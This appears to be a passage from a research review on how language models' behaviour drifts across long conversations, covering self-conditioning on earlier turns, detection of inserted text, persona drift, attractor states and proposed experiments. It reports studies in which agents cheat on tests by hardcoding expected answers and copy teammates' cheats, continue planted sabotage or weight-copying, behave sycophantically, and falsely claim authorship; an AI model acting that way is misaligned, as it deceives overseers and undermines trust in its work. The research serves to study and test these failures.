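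The researchers tested whether particular sentences caused the shifts after reading. On a small selection of conservative texts and political questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and it still changed 90% when they masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. The general outlook of a text can therefore affect answers on subjects that the remaining text barely mentions. This resembles the broad shifts in character after a few biographical facts, but here somebody else's writing was enough to cause the change.

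The models changed their choices as well as their statements. Geng and colleagues had them select tools or actions that implied an opinion. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40% of these choices but only 25% of its stated views. In the persuasion tests, stated views changed mostly within the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. The later changes could come from the model's growing record of its own concessions, more rounds of pressure, or both.

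### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the user's messages and the model's separately. They could start with two chats of the same length, a therapy-like one in which the model had drifted and an ordinary one in which it had not. For each set of user messages, they would prepare two sets of assistant turns, one drifted and one steady. All four histories would end with the same question, such as whether the user should go to a friend's birthday party.

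The assistant turns should come from the model under test, because text from another source might have a different effect. Researchers could generate many answers at each turn and pick a steady one and a drifted one of similar length. They would also need to check that the user's next message made sense after either answer. This seems feasible, since Lu and colleagues found that replaying user messages word for word did not greatly disrupt their conversations.

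Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers for how often the final answer encourages the user to stay away from friends:

| Earlier user messages | Steady assistant turns | Drifted assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 6% |
| Distressed | 10% | 40% |

With these numbers, drifted assistant turns add 5 points when the user is calm and 30 points when the user is distressed. Neither side's words alone would explain the drift, because each side strengthens the other's influence. If the bottom row were 38% and 40% instead, the user's words would cause almost all of the drift. If it were 2% and 40%, the user's distress would do little harm unless the model had already drifted.

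The final message should also vary. If a distressed final message produced the same bad answer after all four histories, that would support Lu and colleagues' view that the latest message matters most. An unrelated final message, such as a question about tax, would show whether the drift continues after the subject changes.

A fixed transcript leaves out how the model's words change the user's replies, which then affect the model, so the experiment would also need a live version. Researchers could copy a conversation at one point, insert an in-persona answer in one copy and an off-persona answer in the other, and let a simulated user continue both. If the model's behaviour differed more between the copies than it did with the user's messages held fixed, the user's reactions would probably account for the extra difference.

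*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* replayed conversations with neutral assistant turns, which shows that the fixed version is practical, but it scored only how well each model completed its task. Running the same procedure on emotional and philosophical conversations and scoring the model's conduct would be a fairly small step.

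## Does a model know which words are its own?

Many of the experiments so far put words in the assistant's turns that the model did not write. They measure self-conditioning properly only if the model treats those words like its own. A model might stick to an answer because it recognises it as its own, or reject one it recognises as foreign. Either reaction would give planted lapses less effect than real ones. But unfamiliar text might also confuse the model and cause extra mistakes, which would make planted lapses appear to have more effect.

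### Confidence as a sign of recognition

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that post-training turns a simulator of many characters into something closer to an agent, which recognises its own output and reacts to it. They measured recognition through the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives token *v* the probability pᵥ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

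Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and ln(*k*) when *k* tokens are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 1.74 is like choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

Chat answers may be more predictable than web pages, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then process one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. A single model with an unusually predictable style couldn't produce that pattern.

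The base version of Llama showed almost no such gap, but the answers came from the post-trained version, so the base model had no text of its own to recognise. OLMo-3 32B is a better comparison because its developers released versions from several stages of training, and each version processed its own text. Its base model also showed essentially no gap. A gap appeared after training on sample answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, it appeared in the user's turn and in plain text too, and reinforcement learning widened it slightly. The gap also grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

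"Recognition" may be a generous word for this. A model's own text consists of tokens that the model considered likely, so low entropy could just be a response to text with few surprises. The surprise of a token is S = −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave it. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and fitted the change in entropy, from H to H′, with

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

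A more surprising token left the model less certain about what came next. The value of β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

The researchers then located a representation of surprise in Llama's activations. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. So the model reacts internally to how expected its input is, although this doesn't require it to represent anything like "I wrote this". G. and Lindsey say they don't know how it determines whether a text is its own.

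In one experiment, Llama wrote answers under eight personas, such as a pirate and a scientist, and then processed them under each persona. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. A model that has slipped out of character and returned may therefore process its own off-persona text with slightly higher entropy.

### Asking the model

A model can also report whether it wrote something. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began the answer themselves with a few words about haggis. When they then asked Llama whether someone else had started its answer, it usually said yes. Next, they replaced the intermediate results that Llama had stored for the user's message with those from a message that asked about haggis. Across five topics, the probability of a yes fell from between 56% and 99% to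 below 1% for four of the topics and 16% for the fifth.

Llama seems to have compared the answer with what it had planned in response to the user's message. This comparison did not use the representations of surprise and entropy, so a model's report about authorship and its change in confidence have different mechanisms. Similarly, Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model normally called a planted word an accident, but claimed to have intended it after researchers inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations.

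Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested eight models on everyday preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text in the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether it had written all of its previous content or someone had inserted some of it.

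They scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

½ × [P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings and 9% of inserted earlier turns. It never flagged its own text, so its balanced accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing or always giving the same reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

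Edited histories consist of complete earlier turns, the kind of insertion that Opus 4.5 flagged least often. The way the researchers asked made a large difference. Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention that text might have been inserted. Its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose to 69–72% when it could reason first or when the question described the signs of foreign text.

The clues were often superficial. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited the unusual format 97% of the time. When it explained why it had flagged an earlier turn, it cited a contradiction with its latest answer half the time. In those cases the model had already changed its answer and used the change as evidence, so recognition may have followed the correction instead of causing it.

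Three sets of harmless transcripts gave equally uneven results. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, with the standard question:

| Model | Programming tasks | Ordinary chats | Other agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 52 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 52 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 74 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 50 | 53 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." A general ability to recognise one's own writing should not depend so much on the task or on whether the work went well.

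### Continuing, correcting or disowning

A model can reject an inserted view without recognising that someone inserted it. When an inserted turn contradicted its preference, Opus 4.5 later returned to its original preference about a third of the time, usually without saying that the turn wasn't its own. The rest of the time, it went along with the inserted view.

Wang and colleagues also had other models reword the inserted text. This multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 in Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and by 23 in Haiku 4.5, but hardly changed how often the models resisted the text by returning to their own preference. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher across the eight models when the text contradicted that preference. A stable preference therefore seems to protect a model more than recognising who wrote the text does.

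The difference between rejecting inserted text and detecting it is even clearer on questions about ethics and power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 rejected the inserted position 87% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% on everyday preferences, but its detection accuracy was lower, at 53% compared with 67%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, and it almost never said that someone else had written it. A model can therefore correct inserted text even when it treats that text as its own mistake.

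The clearest test of off-persona turns used 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights. The researchers stopped each transcript partway through the misconduct and had a model take the next turn. GPT-5.2 did not continue the misconduct about 94% of the time, Haiku 4.5 about 92%, Sonnet 4.5 about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%.

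Most of these models corrected course without comment, acknowledging the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of their responses. Opus 4.5 acknowledged it in about 48%. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. This doesn't establish that it recognised them as someone else's, because it wasn't also tested on comparable misconduct that it had written. It may deny writing anything so unlike its usual behaviour.

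The high rates of good behaviour don't rule out self-conditioning either. GPT-5.2 continued the misconduct about 6% of the time, which could be far more often than it would start such misconduct on its own. The test had no version with a clean history for comparison.

Models rarely disown a turn outright when nobody asks about it. In another test, 14 models continued 198 conversations in which one assistant turn was sometimes foreign. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, even when the foreign turn was about unrelated software in the middle of a conversation about Holocaust denial.

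### The same words from two sources

Several studies compare a model's response to the same text when it appears to be the model's own and when it appears to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the model's answer or in the user's message. For example, the words "The answer is 3" follow a question about 1 + 1. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

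1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason. It was small or negative in reasoning models, which fits the earlier finding that thinking models were unaffected by wrong totals in their history.

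The two placements differ in turn structure as well as apparent authorship. When the error is in the model's own answer, the model continues from that point, but when the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn and can naturally reply, "That's not correct." Tsui therefore limits the claim to the effect of conversational role. A model in a long chat also gets a new turn after each mistake, so the blind spot could be much smaller there. When Tsui took real errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

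*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of apparent and real authorship separately. Models rated code changes either in a new conversation or in a follow-up to the assistant turn that contained the change. When a model rated changes it had written itself, the chance that it would rate a working change above a broken one was 99% in a new conversation and 92% in a follow-up, mainly because it rated its broken code too generously there. For changes written by another model, the chance was 99% even in a follow-up.

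Merely telling a model that it had written a change usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In this test, a change got the more lenient rating only if the model had written it and it appeared in the model's own turn. The pattern was less clear in other tests, where some models were also lenient about risky computer actions that researchers had put in their turns. Khullar and colleagues measured how models judged an action, which may not predict whether they would repeat it.

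In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that labelling an answer as another model's did change how Gemma 3 12B treated it. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and had it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. When they described the first answer as another model's, hiding it made almost no difference (33.2% and 31.3%).

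The label mattered here but not for code, perhaps because code contains many clues to its author. A bare "a" or "b" has none, so the model can use only the label to tell who wrote it.

In a trivial task, choosing the even number from a pair, Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers that were made to look like its own, but only 8.8% of its own correct answers. A model may therefore keep an earlier answer when it is unsure, but change one that is easy to recognise as wrong.

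### A teammate's cheat

Someone else's lapse can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. An honest agent had to fail that test or report it, but an agent could also cheat by writing code to produce the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

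When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. But the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and adding only that sentence made 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat. In a fairer comparison, Vaid put every agent in a team and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the shared record. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

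Vaid also showed agents the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 repeated it when it was presented as their own. So a lapse can affect what a model does next even when it seems to come from someone else, and in this test it had slightly more influence that way. Seeing that a teammate's cheat was accepted may suggest to the agent that the group tolerates cheating, and the cheat also gives it a working method to copy.

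Self-conditioning may still help explain why the cheating continued. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the full conversation, which contained both the teammate's cheat and the agent's own work. Deleting one or the other before the second problem would show which was responsible.

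### Are edited histories a fair test?

Models probably didn't recognise and disown inserted turns often enough to seriously affect most of the experiments on earlier mistakes. Many of those experiments used open models of the kind that hardly ever flagged inserted text, and models rarely mention tampering unless asked. The problem could be greater for recent Claude models, although even Opus 4.5 usually went along with an inserted turn about an everyday preference.

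Planted lapses could still have less effect than real ones even if the model does not explicitly recognise them as planted. In the ratings of program changes, the bias disappeared when a model's own code was replaced with another model's. In Vaid's experiment, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. The agents' cheats may have been better code, but the result still shows that researchers' examples can be poor substitutes for what models produce. This is a reason for caution about the finding that eight reckless replies in the assistant's turns caused almost no broad misalignment, since Gemini and Grok had not written those replies.

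Surprise could make planted arithmetic mistakes look more harmful than real ones. In the running-sum experiment, a correct planted total is usually exactly what the model would have written, but a random wrong total is not. If a model gives its own typical slip a probability of 5% and a random wrong number 0.01%, the slip has a surprise of 3.0 and the random number 9.2. If surprise makes the model less certain about its next answer, as it did in Llama, the random number could cause more new mistakes even if the model doesn't treat it as a sign of a careless speaker.

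Researchers could test this by running the sum many times and collecting the model's own wrong totals. They would then plant these totals in one history and the same number of random wrong totals in another. If accuracy fell much further after the random totals, the original experiment would have overstated the effect of a model's real mistakes.

No published study seems to have made this kind of comparison for persona drift. It would require lapses that the model itself had produced (such as flattery or hostility), equally bad lapses from another model, and a later question on an unrelated subject.

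## Does the drift run away, level off or reverse?

If one lapse makes the next more likely, it might seem that every long conversation must eventually collapse. But a feedback loop can also settle at a low level, depending on how strong the feedback is. Here is a toy model with invented numbers. Suppose that on each turn

chance of a lapse = p₀ + k × (share of earlier turns that were lapses)

where p₀ is the chance with a clean history and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The share of lapses, *x*, stops changing when it produces just enough new lapses to sustain itself:

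x = p₀ + kx, so x = p₀ / (1 − k)

If p₀ is 0.02 and *k* is 0.5, lapses settle at 4% of turns, so the feedback has only doubled them. If *k* is 0.95, they settle at 40%. If *k* is 0.98 or higher, there is no stable level below 100%, and lapses become more common until they occur on every turn.

Reaching these levels can take a very long time. The table shows the average share of lapses in conversations that start with an empty history.

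| *k* | After 10 turns | After 100 turns | After 1,000 turns | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 9% | 13% | 40% |
| 1 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 100% |

After 100 turns, a conversation that will level off at 40% looks almost the same as one that will run away. *Persistent Personas?* reports that 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chat logs. So for most users, the eventual level matters less than how fast lapses build up.

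Conversations also vary widely around these averages. With *k* at 0.95, after 100 turns, lapses will make up an average of 89% of a chat that began with one and 8% of a chat that began well. The overall average is only 9% because few chats begin with a lapse.

### What the measured rates imply

We can do the same calculation with real rates. When users were right but unsure, Simhi and colleagues found that one sycophantic answer followed another 55% of the time, and one non-sycophantic answer followed another 77% of the time. If *s* is the long-run share of sycophantic answers, then

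s = 0.55s + 0.23(1 − s), so s = 0.23 / 0.68 ≈ 34%

This is the toy model with a memory of one turn, where p₀ is 0.23 and *k* is 0.55 − 0.23 = 0.32. The effect of a single lapse shrinks to 32% of its size each turn. After a sycophantic answer, the chance of sycophancy is 55% on the next turn, 41% on the second and 36% on the third, which is nearly back to the long-run level. The true feedback is probably weaker, since similarity between neighbouring questions may have produced part of the 0.32.

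A longer memory would slow this recovery. With a one-turn memory, an old lapse can affect later answers only through the answers in between. But a chat model rereads the whole transcript, so the lapse can keep affecting its answers directly. Suppose all earlier turns counted equally, with the same p₀ and *k*. The long-run level would still be 34%, but a chat that began with a sycophantic answer would be about 7 percentage points more likely to produce one on turn 11 than a chat that began without one. With a one-turn memory, the difference on that turn would be about 0.001 points. Real models are probably somewhere in between, because the latest turn had by far the largest effect in that study but earlier turns also helped predict the next answer.

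None of these rates suggests that lapses run away. But they come from 20-message conversations about trivia and similar questions, and the arithmetic assumes that the feedback stays equally strong throughout. That assumption would fail if a model became more suggestible as the conversation got stranger.

### Copies of a model talking to each other

Some conversations seem to move to a new state and stay there. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described free conversations between two copies of the model. These began with philosophy, moved on to effusive gratitude, and ended in symbols and near-silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

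*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that more than 90% of these conversations ended this way. According to a passage of the findings that IFLScience quotes, most had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by 30 turns, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space.

This also happens with models from other companies. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Several converged on the bliss state, and only one of the six was a Claude model.

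Other models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 self-conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%), but it was performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). The subject a long conversation settles on therefore depends on the model and its training.

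One proposed explanation is that repetition amplifies a small bias in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly passing an image through an AI until it becomes a caricature. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be more than four times as effusive after 30 replies and almost nineteen times as effusive after 60. The escalation would stop only when the model ran out of ways to be more effusive, so an attractor can be the point where a runaway process hits a limit.

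This explanation requires both speakers to have the same bias. A human user would usually change the subject or leave. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation in one variant of the test, they typically stopped after about seven turns. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports that by then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. When Anthropic gave models specific tasks or roles in automated tests, only about 13% of the interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns.

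Self-conversations can't isolate the effect of a model's own turns. Each copy's context contains its own replies and, in place of a user's messages, the other copy's replies, and both sets drift together. A researcher could keep one side's messages and replace the other's, but these studies did not.

It is also unclear how harmful this kind of drift is. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models responded safely to harmful requests more often after self-conversations than without that history. The most aligned responses came after conversations that reached the bliss state. This is surprising because Lu and colleagues found more harmful answers when a model was further from its assistant persona. They also found that pushing the activations of Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant produced mystical, poetic prose. If the bliss state resembles that condition, distance from the assistant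 does not reliably predict harm by itself.

### Debates between models

*Attractor States* tested whether models also settle into characteristic patterns when they have a subject to discuss. In each debate, one model argued for a position and another argued against it, for 20 turns, across 20 controversial topics. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired two different models. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the topic's average to compare replies across debates.

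When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started close to those of other models and gradually moved towards a region specific to that model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, as did runs in which neither speaker had a side to defend.

The study also gives each model a separation score. The score is the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final replies. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the study takes any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets of replies, measured as average squared distances from their centres, and *d* is the distance between those centres, the score equals

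1 + (W_B + d²) / W_A

Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The score is therefore poor evidence of separation, and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own region.

When different models debated each other, they usually ended up closer together. The distance between their final replies was 23.6% smaller on average than when each debated its own copy, although this varied from 68.0% smaller to 1.3% larger. To measure how far one model had moved towards another, the researchers used

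pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

where s_A and s_B are where the two models end up with their own copies, and m_A is where A ends up with B. A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B at all, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so the smaller GPT model seems to be much easier to influence.

Some of this pull may be due to chance. If a model's reply to its own copy happened to be unusually far from its partner's, a reply in a second run would probably be closer even if the partner had no influence. Models with more variable replies would then appear easier to influence. But behaviour also changed visibly. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners began doing so too.

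Opinions did not become steadily more extreme in these debates, in which models rated their agreement with the topic statement from 1 to 5 after each turn. Models with no assigned side each settled at their own level of agreement. When assigned a side, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, and GPT models that had started out opposed sometimes became supportive. As with the bliss conversations, the design does not separate the effect of a model's own turns from that of its partner's.

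### Does drift reach an equilibrium?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift usually levels off. In one of their tests, a model rewrote a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In the other test, models played customers who wanted to exchange a purchase or book a flight.

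On each turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer test, reminders of the goal on turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A grader also gave the models higher scores for keeping to their goals, with the average for Llama-3.1-70B rising from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5.

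To estimate where the divergence *D* would settle in the rewriting test, they fitted the equation

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t

which gives a resting level of −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05, so the level was 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative *b* as a restoring force, meaning that the model tends to return after drifting too far.

A negative *b* doesn't require any such force. We can rearrange the equation as

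D_{t+1} = a + (1 + b)·D_t

Here 1 + b is the amount that carries over from one turn to the next, like *k* in the toy model. For Llama-3.1-70B it is −0.05, which is close to zero. Unrelated turns that vary randomly around a fixed average would give the same result, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. So the fit is compatible with a conversation that never drifted.

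Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, 1 + b is −1.44. If that were accurate, the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling. The researchers report that reminders lowered the resting level, but for Llama-3.1-70B the fitted level rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The measure could also miss self-conditioning. GPT-4.1 received the same conversation history as the model under test, including that model's earlier mistakes. If those mistakes affected both models in the same way, the divergence between them would not change. A high but steady divergence may only mean that Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently. Dongre and colleagues did not vary the model's earlier turns, so they don't show whether those turns contributed to drift or limited it.

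### Assigned characters fade

*Persistent Personas?* tested the opposite case, where a model starts far from its assistant persona. The researchers instructed seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and had 102 rounds of conversation with each. In one version, the user interviewed the character about topics like its childhood and favourite books. In the other, the user asked ordinary questions, such as how to make shortbread.

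The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and tested how well the model still played its character. Performance fell in both versions, but further with ordinary questions. The models' scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards the scores the same models got with no character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the character's answers from ordinary ones.

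The models also became safer as they lost their characters. When Gemma 3 27B first played Lestat and the user asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, it described where to strike. After 102 rounds, it refused. Larger models kept more of the character, but not all of it.

The characters faded even though the context still contained many in-character answers, so a model's earlier turns do not always keep it in a role. The models kept more of the character in the interviews, where they continued to give in-character answers, but the questions also invited such answers.

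The study did not replace any of the model's turns, so it can't show why the characters faded. The instruction's influence may have weakened. The ordinary questions may also have produced assistant-like answers, which then made the next answer more assistant-like. In that case, self-conditioning would help restore the assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues describe a similar recovery. The first message in the conversation told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the model's activations moved far from the assistant persona. They moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward it when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After enough practical questions, they returned to the normal range. The user then asked how to get a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the runs, though it had consistently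 answered earlier unethical questions.

This was one conversation, and the practical questions, rather than the model's own answers, may have brought it back. But it shows that a model can recover while its off-persona turns, and the instruction that produced them, are still in the context.

### Long sessions of agent work

Real work sessions are much longer than any of these tests. An earlier version of *ContextEcho* (Ding and colleagues, May 2026) shows in more detail when drift begins. It uses three donated sessions with an AI agent, which are 3,746 to 9,643 turns long by that version's count. One was mostly programming, one was work on a manuscript, and the third involved other documents.

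The researchers copied the conversation at various points and asked each copy one of 25 questions, so the questions did not affect the original conversation. They covered the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user, and attitudes to coding. The main results come from the five coding questions, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs.

As in the later version, a grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler minus the average score after the real session. Across 23 models, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6. The gap disappeared for almost every model when the questions were purely factual, such as 7 times 8.

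The researchers also tested four Claude models near the start of the main session:

| Turn | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 0.4. In three of the models, the gap appeared within 25 turns and then stayed roughly level, while Opus 4.1 never showed a clear gap. Sonnet 4.5 already had a large gap after a single turn, so this doesn't look like a slow accumulation of lapses.

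The plateau may partly result from the method. The paper describes the session text as about 30,000 characters long. If every late test used an extract of that length, a model tested at turn 1,500 had no more text in its context than one tested at turn 500, so we would have little reason to expect more drift.

Agents often compact a long session, which means replacing old messages with a summary to save space. If accumulated old turns caused the drift, compaction should reduce it. In 20 comparisons across four models and five compactions, Ding and colleagues found that the gap grew about as often as it shrank. This is only modest evidence against accumulation as the cause, because a summary may preserve whatever caused the drift.

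A reminder of about 80 tokens restored nearly all the models to their usual assistant manner. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted for at least 20 further turns. But the reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which practically answered some of the questions. It also raised scores close to the maximum in models that had not drifted, so its effect is weak evidence about what caused the drift.

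The drift also had a practical drawback. When the researchers told the four Claude models to output a single command with no explanation, their answers were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler. But drift did not always make the models worse at the task. Three models chose the details of an agent's next action more accurately after an extract from the real session than after one from a different task, probably because the real session contained useful information.

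Like the later version, this one does not isolate a model's own turns.

### When the history contains both kinds of turn

Most long conversations contain far more good turns than bad ones. On the Bayesian account of persona inference, the direction of the pull depends on how much evidence each kind provides. Suppose each bad turn multiplies the odds of an off-persona character by *r*, and each good turn multiplies them by a smaller number *g*, below 1. The two cancel out when the share of bad turns is

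f = ln(1/g) / (ln(r) + ln(1/g))

When the share of off-persona turns is above *f*, the evidence increasingly favours the off-persona character, and when it is below *f*, the evidence favours the assistant. If *r* is 5 and *g* is 0.95, *f* is about 3%. Lowering *g* to 0.5 makes good turns stronger evidence for the assistant and raises *f* to about 30%. Nardo's Waluigi argument, that collapse is easier than recovery, amounts to the claim that *f* is close to zero.

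The threshold always falls between the two characters' rates of bad turns. With *r* at 5 and *g* at 0.95, the threshold is 3%, while the assistant lapses in about 1% of turns and the other character in about 6%. Whichever character the model is playing, it will therefore mostly produce evidence for that character, so both states are stable. In the toy model at the start of the section, by contrast, every conversation eventually reaches the same level as long as *k* is low enough.

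Researchers could test which picture is right by editing histories so that 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the assistant's turns are lapses, then plotting how often the next turn is a lapse. Drift levels off wherever this curve crosses from above to below the line on which the next-turn rate equals the share of lapses in the history. One such crossing would fit the toy model. Two such crossings, with a tipping point between them, would mean that a conversation can get stuck at a high lapse rate that it would rarely have reached by itself.

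The evidence suggests that practical requests move a model towards its assistant persona and open-ended conversation can move it away. The broker and the fictional characters faded when the user asked for ordinary help, while the copies of Claude had no task and their conversation drifted into expressions of bliss. But in all of these cases the user's messages and the model's answers changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

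Ding and colleagues come closer to showing what an assistant-like turn can do. After the long session, they added a single exchange in which the user asks for a list of files and the assistant replies with just "ls". When they then asked for another bare command, the model obeyed about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% when they added only the reminder about being an AI assistant. One good example can evidently outweigh a long history when the next request is very similar. The exchange had no effect on questions about the model's preferences, so the model seems to have copied the format without returning to the assistant persona more generally.

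Researchers could use the broker conversation to test whether a model's own assistant-like turns can restore the whole persona. They could replay it with the same user messages but rewrite Qwen's helpful explanations in the broker's voice, keeping the information the same. If Qwen still refused the passport request half the time, the user's practical questions would be enough to explain the recovery. If it went back to complying every time, its own assistant-like answers must have contributed to the recovery.
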